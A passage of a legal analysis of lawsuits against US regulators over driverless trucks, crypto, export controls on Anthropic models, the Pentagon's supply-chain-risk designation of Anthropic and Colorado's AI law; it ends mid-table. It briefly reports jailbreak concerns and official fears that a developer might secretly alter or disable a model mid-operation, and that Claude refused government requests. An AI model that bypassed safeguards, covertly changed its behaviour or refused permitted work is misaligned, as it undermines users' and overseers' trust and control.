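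The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) that an agency may change its position in this way if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons. It need not prove the new policy better than the old one. Opponents of the exemption have 60 days, until early December 2026, to petition an appeals court.

The triangle rule still binds everyone else, though in February 2026 FMCSA removed liquid-burning flares from the list of permitted devices. The agency was already preparing a wider rule on driverless trucks when it refused the first request. *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the Department of Transportation was still setting out plans for such rules.

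### What the suit achieved

CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company* (2025) reports that Aurora dropped the case as a result of the waiver, which makes the suit look successful. The government had the usual reason to avoid a judgment, but no published document describes a bargain, and FMCSA had a good chance of winning in court.

The timing fits a change of leadership better. President Trump took office ten days after Aurora sued, and his administration kept fighting the case for more than eight months, which disappointed some in the industry. The Senate confirmed Derek Barrs to head FMCSA in early October, and the agency granted the waiver the following week, according to Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks*. The five-year exemption came a year later, when Aurora no longer had a lawsuit to use as leverage.

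Aurora seems to have considered this possibility from the start. Its president, Ossa Fisher, wrote the day it sued that the company looked forward to working with transport leaders under the incoming administration (Fisher (2025), in *Standing Up for Safety*). Aurora had only 60 days to challenge the refusal, so suing also preserved its claim while it waited to see what the new officials would do.

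The suit was probably useful as a fallback and as a way to keep the issue in front of the agency, but the new leadership probably decided the outcome. The change of president alone was not enough, since the litigation continued for months afterward. Aurora might have received a waiver just as soon by filing the narrower application that FMCSA had invited. The refusal had not stopped Aurora's launch, so the waiver mainly saved it the cost and awkwardness of sending people out with warning triangles.

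The court never ruled, so it is still unsettled whether an agency may demand better evidence for an alternative than it has for its own rule.

### Two companies that won

Two financial companies took similar disputes to judgment, and both gained permission to sell their products. Neither case involved AI, and neither company was asking for an exemption in the strict sense.

Grayscale, an investment firm, ran a large trust that held bitcoin and wanted to list it on a stock exchange as a fund that anyone could trade. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused in June 2022, reasoning that the exchange could not adequately detect fraud and manipulation in the bitcoin market. But the SEC had already approved funds that held bitcoin futures, which are contracts on bitcoin's later price. The exchange relied on the same surveillance arrangement for both kinds of fund, and Grayscale showed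 that the prices of bitcoin and its futures moved together 99.9% of the time.

In *Grayscale Investments v. SEC* (2023), three judges of the appeals court in Washington unanimously held that the refusal was arbitrary because the SEC had not adequately explained why it treated similar products differently. They did not find that the fund was safe for investors. The SEC could have refused again for another reason, but in January 2024 it approved Grayscale's fund and ten similar ones. Its chairman, Gary Gensler, cited the ruling when he explained the approvals.

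Grayscale succeeded because it had a close comparison, so the judges did not have to weigh technical evidence themselves. Aurora's comparison was weaker. In 2020 FMCSA exempted tank-truck operators from the same requirement for steady-burning lamps so that they could use pulsating amber brake lights. That exemption covered a whole section of the industry, but it followed a trucking company's record of fewer rear-end crashes with such lights, and the tank trucks still had drivers to put out warning triangles.

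Kalshi runs an exchange for contracts that pay out if a certain event happens. In 2023 it proposed contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) prohibited them that September. By statute, the CFTC can ban contracts it finds contrary to the public interest if they involve activities such as war, terrorism, "gaming" or conduct that breaks federal or state law. The CFTC argued that betting on an election is gaming and that many states forbid it.

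Judge Jia Cobb ruled for Kalshi in September 2024. She held that the statute refers to the event behind the contract, and that an election is neither a game nor illegal, so the CFTC had no power to consider whether the contracts were in the public interest. An appeals court declined to suspend her ruling, and Kalshi opened election trading in October, before the presidential vote. The CFTC, under new leadership, dropped its appeal in May 2025.

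Judge Cobb ruled ten weeks after *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*. Under *Chevron*, the CFTC could have asked her to accept any reasonable reading of "gaming", so the change may help companies like Kalshi. An AI company is in a similar position if an agency refuses permission because of what a word in the statute means, but it is in Aurora's position if the refusal rests on test results.

### Suing over delay

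If an agency does not answer, a company can sue under the APA for unreasonable delay. Under *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the company must point to a specific step that the law requires the agency to take. It can therefore sue over an unanswered exemption application, which FMCSA has to grant or deny, but not over the agency's general slowness to modernise its rules.

Courts then weigh the factors from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), including any timetable set by Congress, whether the delay threatens health or only money, what the company loses by waiting, and what other work the agency would have to put off. An understaffed agency therefore has a partial defence. Courts set no fixed limit on delay, but in 2004 the appeals court in Washington gave the federal energy regulator 45 days to answer a petition it had left unanswered for more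 than six years.

Federal truck-safety law sets a target of 180 days for deciding on an exemption, so Aurora and Waymo could have sued over the delay in mid-2023, about a year and a half before FMCSA refused them. They would have had a reasonable argument, though judges often tolerate delays of a year or two. Winning would only have made FMCSA decide sooner, and it would probably still have refused them on the evidence they had submitted.

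In July 2022, the crypto exchange Coinbase asked the SEC to write rules for digital assets. In April 2023, it asked an appeals court in Philadelphia to order a reply. The SEC refused the request that December, while the court was still supervising the case, and Coinbase challenged the refusal. In January 2025, the court found the SEC's explanation inadequate and told it to provide a better one, but did not order it to write any rules. Within weeks, the SEC, under a new administration, set up a task force to work on rules.

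## Suing over national-security bans and exclusions

Federal officials can restrict an AI product, or bar the government from using it, on national-security grounds. A company has fewer ways to contest such a decision than an ordinary rule. In 2026 the Commerce Department restricted who could use two of the newest models from Anthropic, which develops Claude, and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) excluded Claude from its supply chain.

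### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was disabling access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the government had ordered it to suspend access for non-US nationals. The company described the order as an "export controls directive" that cited national-security authorities, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Officials were worried about reported ways of "jailbreaking" the models, or bypassing their safeguards against misuse. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and common to other models.

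The order was an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company. Commerce can send one privately when it finds that an activity may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. It has mostly used these letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and it often follows them with a public rule. Just Security called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. The order covered foreign nationals everywhere. It could reach those living in the United States because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The order also departed from the administration's earlier policy, which included rescinding the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule on chip and model exports.

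American users lost access too. To comply without cutting them off, Anthropic would have had to establish every user's nationality, including that of people at American companies that reach Claude through their own software. Email addresses and payment cards do not show nationality, so switching the models off was probably the only quick way to comply.

It is debatable whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Customers exchange text with the model, but its weights stay on servers that the company controls. Commerce has long advised that letting customers use software over the internet, without sending them a copy, is generally not an export of that software. But the export statute also lets the government control what Americans do in support of foreign weapons programmes, even if they ship nothing. That power fits a hosted model better, though it is harder to see how it justifies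 cutting off all foreign users, including those with no connection to such programmes.

### The claims that remain

A company generally cannot take these arguments to court under the APA. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. § 4821) exempts what officials do under the Act from the APA's public-comment requirements and judicial-review provisions, including section 706. The main exception is for penalties, which the government can impose only after offering a hearing.

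The exemption removes most of the law that helps companies in other disputes. A company cannot argue that an is-informed letter is arbitrary and capricious, as Aurora argued about regulators' refusal to allow its warning lights. It also gets little help from *Loper Bright*, because the Supreme Court based that decision on section 706. Companies can still make three kinds of argument.

Even when a company cannot sue under the APA, a court can stop an official who acts entirely outside the statute, but the company has to show more than a mistaken reading of it. In 2020 Commerce put Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile maker, on its list of restricted companies over alleged forced labour. The company argued that the Export Control Reform Act did not allow Commerce to list companies for human rights abuses. The D.C. Circuit ruled against it in 2022 because it could not point to a clear and specific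 limit that Commerce had broken. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court described this type of claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". A company arguing that a hosted model is not an export would face the same standard.

The Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case about an employee the CIA had dismissed, that Congress must speak very clearly if it wants to bar constitutional claims. The export statute does not mention constitutional claims, so a company could still argue that an order violates the Constitution because the government was punishing the company for its speech or had denied it a fair chance to respond.

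An older free-speech argument also dates from the 1990s, when the government required export licences for encryption software. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that licensing the export of encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 a federal appeals court in Ohio held that source code is protected speech. Neither case dealt with software that answers its users, and a court might treat access to a model as a service rather than speech.

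**The company defends itself against a penalty.** A company could ignore the letter and contest the order when the government tried to punish it. Few would, because each violation can bring a civil fine of $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

Retaliation would probably have been Anthropic's best claim. Just Security reported speculation that the government had singled the company out, given its dispute with the Department of War earlier in the year. The claim would be stronger if other developers' models had the same weaknesses and Commerce left them alone. But the government had a specific safety reason, which makes retaliation harder to prove, and it could ask a judge to examine classified evidence in private.

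### Legion LegalTech's suit

Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic, sued over the order and later dropped the case. Such a customer can show an injury because it lost a product it was paying for. Causation is harder to show because the order did not require Anthropic to cut off American users. The customer would have to persuade a judge that a complete shutdown was the predictable result of the order. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from the fuel producers in *Diamond Alternative Energy*.

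The customer would then face the same APA exemption as Anthropic. Its constitutional claims would be weaker, because the government had no dispute with the customer and gave it no order that it could call a punishment.

Access to the models has since returned, so a suit to restore it would have little purpose, and the APA offers no damages for lost business. A customer could argue that the dispute might recur because the government could send another such letter, but the customer would need some reason to think that the next order would cut it off too. Because the case ended without a judgment, it is still unclear whether Commerce may use an is-informed letter to control access to a hosted model.

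### The voluntary review of frontier models

Executive Order 14409 provides for an officially voluntary government review of frontier models. The government has not published the framework for the review, which makes the review even harder to challenge than a private letter.

A developer can decline a voluntary review without breaking the law, so there is no final decision with legal consequences to challenge. If it agrees, it will have trouble blaming the government for the delay and cost. The APA does not cover the president's order itself, and a campaign group that thinks the review is too weak would probably lack standing. A challenger also needs to know what officials ask for and what they do with the answers.

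A company could still argue that the review is voluntary in name only. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission wrote to book distributors about titles it found objectionable, thanking them in advance for their cooperation and reminding them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship, although the commission had no power to punish anyone. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously let the NRA sue a New York official who allegedly pressed insurers to stop doing business with it.

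Both cases involved threats against speech. An AI developer would need similar evidence, such as an email linking its refusal to an export restriction. An is-informed letter sent soon after the developer turned down a review would also help, though timing alone might not be enough. Most developers want government contracts and good relations with officials, so a company that felt pressured would probably comply.

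Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, has sued for records of the review. Such suits normally rest on the Freedom of Information Act, which avoids many of these obstacles. Anyone may request records, and a requester who is refused can sue without showing any other harm. The agency must justify what it withholds, and the judge decides afresh whether the law allows it.

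The government can withhold classified material, companies' confidential business information and internal advice given before a decision. It has a weaker case for withholding a framework that officials have adopted and now apply, because the Supreme Court has long held that the exemption for internal advice does not cover an agency's working law. So Protect Democracy might get the rules of the review but not the test results for a particular model. Winning would not change the review, but the documents could give a developer the evidence it needs to show pressure.

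### Anthropic and the Department of War

In its other dispute, Anthropic was trying to keep two restrictions it had set on the military's use of Claude, and the government wanted them removed. Aurora, by contrast, sued so that its trucks could do more.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military users barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses a target and fires without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably and existing surveillance law did not deal with what AI makes possible.

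In late 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but not these two. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to the military and essential to it.

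Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3, and within days the Department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

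Anthropic had to sue twice because the Department relied on two statutes. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under the newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, has no such restriction, so Anthropic went to a district court in San Francisco to challenge the Department's use of it, along with the two social media announcements. It filed both cases on March 9.

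The two courts initially disagreed. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures before her while the case continued, though she did not require the Department to use Claude. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of how the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court sped up the case, but the 180 days for removing Claude ran out about three weeks before it ruled.

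| | San Francisco, August 27, 2026 | Washington, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
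| Government action before the court | The president's ban, Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors, and the designation | Exclusion from the Department's supply chain |
| Why the government acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | Anthropic lost, 2–1 |

### The judgment for Anthropic

Judge Lin began with the First Amendment. In a retaliation case, the plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government must then prove it would have done the same without the speech.

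The government argued that a contract negotiation involves no speech. Lin rejected this because Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly debated the military use of AI, a matter of obvious public concern. The evidence of motive was unusually direct. In his announcement, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". A four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, the main justification for the designation, listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen.

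The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin found that the government had not proved this. The two restrictions had been in place for about two years, during which the Department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. Nobody had recorded a concern about supply chain risk until the disagreement became public. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

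She also ruled for Anthropic on the other main points:

- The government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond before acting, and had shown no urgency that excused it.
- Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in section 3252. The Department also admitted procedural errors, which she found were not harmless.
- The designation was arbitrary and capricious. The record contained no account of any less intrusive measure that officials had considered, although the statute requires them to find that none is reasonably available.
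- Hegseth had no authority to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Section 3252 covers only certain national security systems.

Anthropic lost outright only on its claim that the president had exceeded his powers. This had little practical effect, because Lin held that most of the agencies that carried out his ban had violated the APA, which forbids an agency to impose a sanction without legal authority. Agencies that had taken no relevant action, or only interim steps, won on the APA claim. Lin cancelled the designation and issued a permanent injunction (Gellis and Masnick 2026, *supply chain risk*). The judgment does not stop the Department from choosing another supplier.

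### The ruling for the government

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Republican presidents appointed all three, so the split did not follow party lines.

Most of the disagreement was about the definition of a supply chain risk. The Act defines it as the risk that any person may sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function to, take data from or "otherwise manipulate" a product to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use. Anthropic argued that this requires ill intent, but the majority disagreed. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging,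 operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. The relevant question under the statute was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

The facts fit that reading fairly easily. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority stressed that Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and that these restrictions had more than once blocked government users' requests. A recent dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Department unsure that the model would follow instructions.

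The constitutional claims failed too. The majority found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also found that prompt notice and then a fair chance to contest the exclusion satisfied due process. The Act normally requires notice before an exclusion, but lets an agency head postpone notice for an urgent national-security reason.

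Henderson thought Congress had aimed the Act at "nefarious actors" and deception. She objected that, under the majority's reading, a contractor counts as a risk if it is willing and able to enforce contract limits that the Department finds unreasonable.

### Two readings of similar words

The rulings differ partly because the statutes do. The newer definition uses the broader "any person" instead of "an adversary", and the more neutral "manipulate" instead of "subvert". An American company with no hostile ties could fall outside the older statute and inside the newer one. Congress's later choice of wider words supports the majority.

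The rest of the 2018 definition is less clear. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it. That supports Henderson's reading, since sabotage and malicious functions are hostile acts. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item, and a person can extract data without malice, which favours the majority.

The consequences of the majority's reading count against it. Anyone who designs software arranges and controls what it does, and nearly every developer of a frontier model trains it to refuse some requests, such as help with biological weapons. If intent is irrelevant, the definition covers all these developers, and the only remaining limits are the Secretary's own findings that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would work. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*,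 criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when the legislative record describes the threats Congress had in mind.

The government's side answers that a tool that refuses to work does a military commander the same harm whatever the supplier's motive. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. That risk is a good reason for the Department to buy a different model, but a weaker reason to think that Congress meant the label for a supplier that disclosed its limits in a contract.

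### How far the judges trusted officials

Both courts interpreted the statutory definitions for themselves, as *Loper Bright* requires. They differed most in how much they trusted the officials' account of the danger. The D.C. Circuit said the Department deserved "more deference" on national-security assessments. Lin accepted that courts owe deference on such matters, but she checked the officials' explanation against what they had said and done at the time.

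Michael warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. In San Francisco, Anthropic showed that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Department has it, and the government did not rebut this. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining concern was whether it could trust Anthropic, including a fear that the company would secretly train its own policy views into a future version.

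The majority in Washington relied on restrictions already in the model. Lin had considered one of the refusals the government cited, which involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin found that Amodei had told the Department, before it acted, that Anthropic had no objection to the overseas operation. She also found that the two contested limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

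The military tests each new Claude model before using it, so it can see much of what the model will refuse. But no test covers every request a soldier might make, and Anthropic acknowledges that models can behave unexpectedly. The Department's unease about relying on a supplier that disagreed with it was therefore reasonable. That unease does not explain why Hegseth also tried to stop contractors from using Claude for non-military work, and Lin's judgment is much stronger on that point. The D.C. Circuit did not have to defend that wider ban, because the petitions concerned only the exclusion from the Department's supply chain.

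The rulings conflict on why the Department acted and on whether it could give notice afterwards. Earlier cases against the government support Lin's ruling on both points. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit itself held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence behind the president's order to sell its wind farms. In 2021 a federal judge in Washington blocked the Defense Department's listing of the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company. The Department had relied largely on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder, which the judge found insufficient. Two months later, the Department agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list.

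### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, 2026, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority's reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when nothing suggests a bad motive, and that the Department skipped the notice Congress required.

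Appeals courts seldom grant such requests. But in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant this one, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20. If the full court takes the case, it would normally set aside the September judgment while it reconsiders.

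Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's judgment. That appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit, where the government's earlier appeal against the preliminary injunction was already on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the two appeals courts disagreed on retaliation or notice, the Supreme Court would be more likely to hear the dispute.

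For now, the Department may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, while Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's other business with contractors and civilian agencies. Anthropic had told her that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The September ruling also affects developers that have never been in a dispute, because a company that insists on limits on use when selling to the military now risks exclusion, not just the loss of one contract.

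### Suppliers that want to be chosen

Both courts accepted that the government may choose its suppliers. A company that thinks an agency chose unlawfully can usually challenge the choice in the Court of Federal Claims through a suit called a bid protest, but only if it is an "interested party". This requirement can shut out AI companies, as it did in *Percipient.ai v. United States* (2025).

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, gave CACI a single contract for a system to store its data and help detect objects in the images. Percipient.ai thought its computer-vision product could do the detection, but it had not bid because it could not supply the entire system. Federal law requires agencies to prefer existing commercial products where practicable, and to have their main contractors do the same. Percipient sued, alleging that the agency had let CACI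 develop new software without properly considering Percipient's product.

The Court of Federal Claims dismissed the case. In 2024 a panel of the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in such disputes, revived it. The panel reasoned that otherwise hardly anyone could enforce the preference for commercial products after the agency awarded the main contract. The full court reversed the panel in August 2025, holding that an interested party must be an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the contract award. A company that hopes only to become a subcontractor does not qualify.

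Palantir, a data-analysis company, had succeeded under the same law because it wanted to bid for the main contract. It sued in 2016 after the Army planned to pay for developing a new battlefield intelligence system without properly considering products already on the market. The Federal Circuit upheld Palantir's win in 2018, and the Army chose the company for the work in 2019.

Many AI developers are closer to Percipient's position than to Palantir's, because their models reach the government inside a larger contractor's product. Claude reached the military partly in this way. After *Percipient.ai*, such a developer generally cannot bring a bid protest when an agency lets the main contractor use something else. Anthropic could sue because the Department had formally excluded it, and the 2018 Act gives a company that receives notice of such an exclusion its own right to sue. If an agency quietly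 told its contractors to avoid a model, the developer would have a much harder case.

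## Suing states and cities over AI rules

Companies challenging a state's AI rules get little help from *Loper Bright*, because the APA covers only federal agencies. Each state decides how far its courts defer to its own agencies. Florida's constitution has forbidden such deference since 2018. Colorado's Supreme Court treats an agency's reading of a statute as useful evidence but rejects a reasonable reading if it finds a better one. California's courts give an agency's reading more or less weight depending on the circumstances, much as under *Skidmore*. Illinois courts still defer substantially to an agency that administers an ambiguous statute.

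A company that thinks a state agency broke state law normally has to go to state court, as the Teamsters did over California's rules for driverless trucks. The Supreme Court held in *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1984) that federal judges may not order state officials to obey state law. In federal court the company therefore needs a federal argument, usually a constitutional one. It could also argue that a federal statute overrides the state's rule, but Congress has passed no general AI statute that would.

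### Colorado's 2024 act and xAI's complaint

In May 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, the first broad state law against discrimination by AI systems. It covered "high-risk" systems, those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Developers and the businesses that used their systems had to disclose risks and take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The businesses also had to carry out impact assessments. A violation could cost $20,000. Only the state attorney general could enforce the act, and he could also make rules under it.

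Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations, and in August 2025 the attorney general, Philip Weiser, called it "really problematic". That month legislators postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026, without changing its content.

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which develops the Grok model and has since become SpaceXAI, sued Weiser in federal court in Denver. A company can challenge a state law without first breaking it, but it must show that the law arguably covers what it does and that it has good reason to expect enforcement. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) contains six counts on four constitutional grounds: free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. The speech claims matter most for AI generally, and xAI also raises them in its suit against California.

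On interstate commerce, xAI argued that the act regulated deals made entirely outside Colorado. Its example was a health company with no Colorado office that uses Grok in a medical decision about a Colorado resident at one of its clinics in another state. This is a fair criticism of the drafting but a weak reason to block the whole act. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork sold in the state, although most of the farms it affected were elsewhere. xAI has many registered users in Colorado, and a judge could bar enforcement only for decisions made in other states.

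The due process claim was that the act was too vague to give fair warning. Under its definition of "substantial factor", a judge who used AI to list applicants' law schools and grades in a spreadsheet might have been running a high-risk system. xAI thought the attorney general's rulemaking power made the vagueness worse, because one official could decide both what the act meant and whom to pursue. But rules can also cure vagueness, because a federal court must consider how the enforcing agency has narrowed a state law's terms before striking the law down as vague.

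The equal protection claim concerned an exemption under which widening a pool of applicants to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" did not count as discrimination. xAI argued that Colorado was thereby promoting a kind of discrimination it favored. Colorado could answer that the exemption permitted such efforts without requiring them, and that the act covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact. The claim looks stronger against the duty of care, because a developer that has to prevent unequal outcomes may well adjust its system by race or sex to be safe.

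### The Justice Department joins in

The Justice Department relied only on that argument when it joined the suit on April 24. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join an equal protection case if the US attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. Colorado did not object, and the judge let the department join the same day. Proskauer's *Federal government intervenes in case seeking to invalidate Colorado AI law* quotes the department's argument that Colorado's act "compels AI developers and deployers to discriminate".

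Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law* connects the Justice Department's intervention to President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and attempts to override state AI laws in Congress have failed so far. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* therefore suggests that the government may now try to get the same result through the courts.

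### A pause by agreement

On the day the department joined, the parties asked the court to suspend the case and enforcement of the act. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung did so on April 27. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* gives the terms:

- xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after the attorney general finally adopts rules under the 2024 act or whatever replaces it.
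- The attorney general may not start enforcement, or even an investigation, over anything that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.
- Both terms also apply to any law passed in the same legislative session that amends or replaces the act.

Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) described the practical effect correctly. xAI had not won anything on the merits, though readers of such headlines could easily think it had, and it had not yet filed its request for an injunction. Chung's reasons for the pause were that it would save the parties money and the court time, and would not hurt anyone else. He did not discuss whether the act was constitutional.

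It is also unclear whether the order protects only xAI or other developers too. Jenner & Block describes a promise not to enforce the act against xAI. The order itself bars enforcement over violations in general and does not limit this to xAI, and Bloomberg Government read it as a general bar. Relying on the broader reading would be risky for another developer, because it is not a party to the case and might have no way to hold the state to the order.

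### The replacement act

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, so the 2024 act never took effect. The new Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, the new act drops the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the required risk-management programmes, and focuses on telling people about decisions that went against them.

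Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains how the act works. It covers technology that processes personal data and whose output "materially influences" a decision on subjects such as jobs, credit or housing, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. The act does not cover clerical uses, so it probably does not cover the judge's spreadsheet. A business must give notice that it uses such a system. A lender that refuses someone a loan, for example, must also explain in plain language what part the system played and how the applicant can exercise their rights. These include the right to correct wrong data, but not a score or a prediction.

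The repeal did not make xAI's suit moot, because the April order lets the company amend its complaint to challenge the replacement law. But xAI now has much less to challenge. Without the duty of care, the equal protection claim, which was the Justice Department's only claim, is much weaker. xAI can still object to compulsory disclosures, and it could repeat its arguments on vagueness and interstate commerce, though the replacement has narrower definitions and lower costs. If xAI dropped the case now, it would probably lose the legal fees it has asked for, since the Supreme Court held in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025) that a plaintiff needs a lasting judgment to recover them.

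xAI thus got much of what it wanted without a ruling, as Aurora did, and its suit is similarly hard to credit or dismiss as the cause. Colorado's leaders had wanted to revise the act since 2024, and the June start date was close. On the other hand, xAI noted on April 9 that nobody had introduced an amending bill in that year's session, and five weeks later the governor had signed one.

### The attorney general's rules

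The suit's timetable now depends on Weiser's rulemaking. According to the Colorado Department of Law (2026), the new act requires him to make rules on explanations after an adverse decision and on consumers' rights, and allows him to make rules on the rest. He published a draft in August and a revised one on October 6, and held a hearing on October 26. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, he must adopt the required rules before January 1.

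Businesses have objected to the pace. The attorney general's office promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) replied for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise does not bind the office later, and asked for twelve months between final rules and the start of any duties. Crenshaw also criticised the office for publishing no estimate of compliance costs. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC and two allies, have asked for stronger rules.

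The April order may give companies some of the time they are asking for. If Weiser adopts the rules on December 15, xAI would have until January 12, 2027, to request an injunction. If the judge then took two months to decide, the state could not act on anything that happened before late March. Weiser's last term ends in January, but the order would bind his successor because it restrains the office.

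The docket through mid-November shows no request for an injunction, which was not yet due, and no ruling on any of xAI's claims.

The Chamber also has a statutory argument. Crenshaw argues that the draft presumes "material influence" more readily than the statute does. If the final rules keep that presumption, a business could ask a Colorado state court to strike it down. The judge would have to interpret the statute, giving the attorney general's view whatever weight its reasoning deserves. Such a suit would be the closest equivalent in this dispute to a *Loper Bright* case, but a federal court could not hear it.

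### California and Minnesota

In two other states xAI asked for an early injunction and lost.

| State law | xAI sued | Law took effect or will do so | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: disclosure of training data | December 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | Injunction refused in March 2026; xAI appealed |
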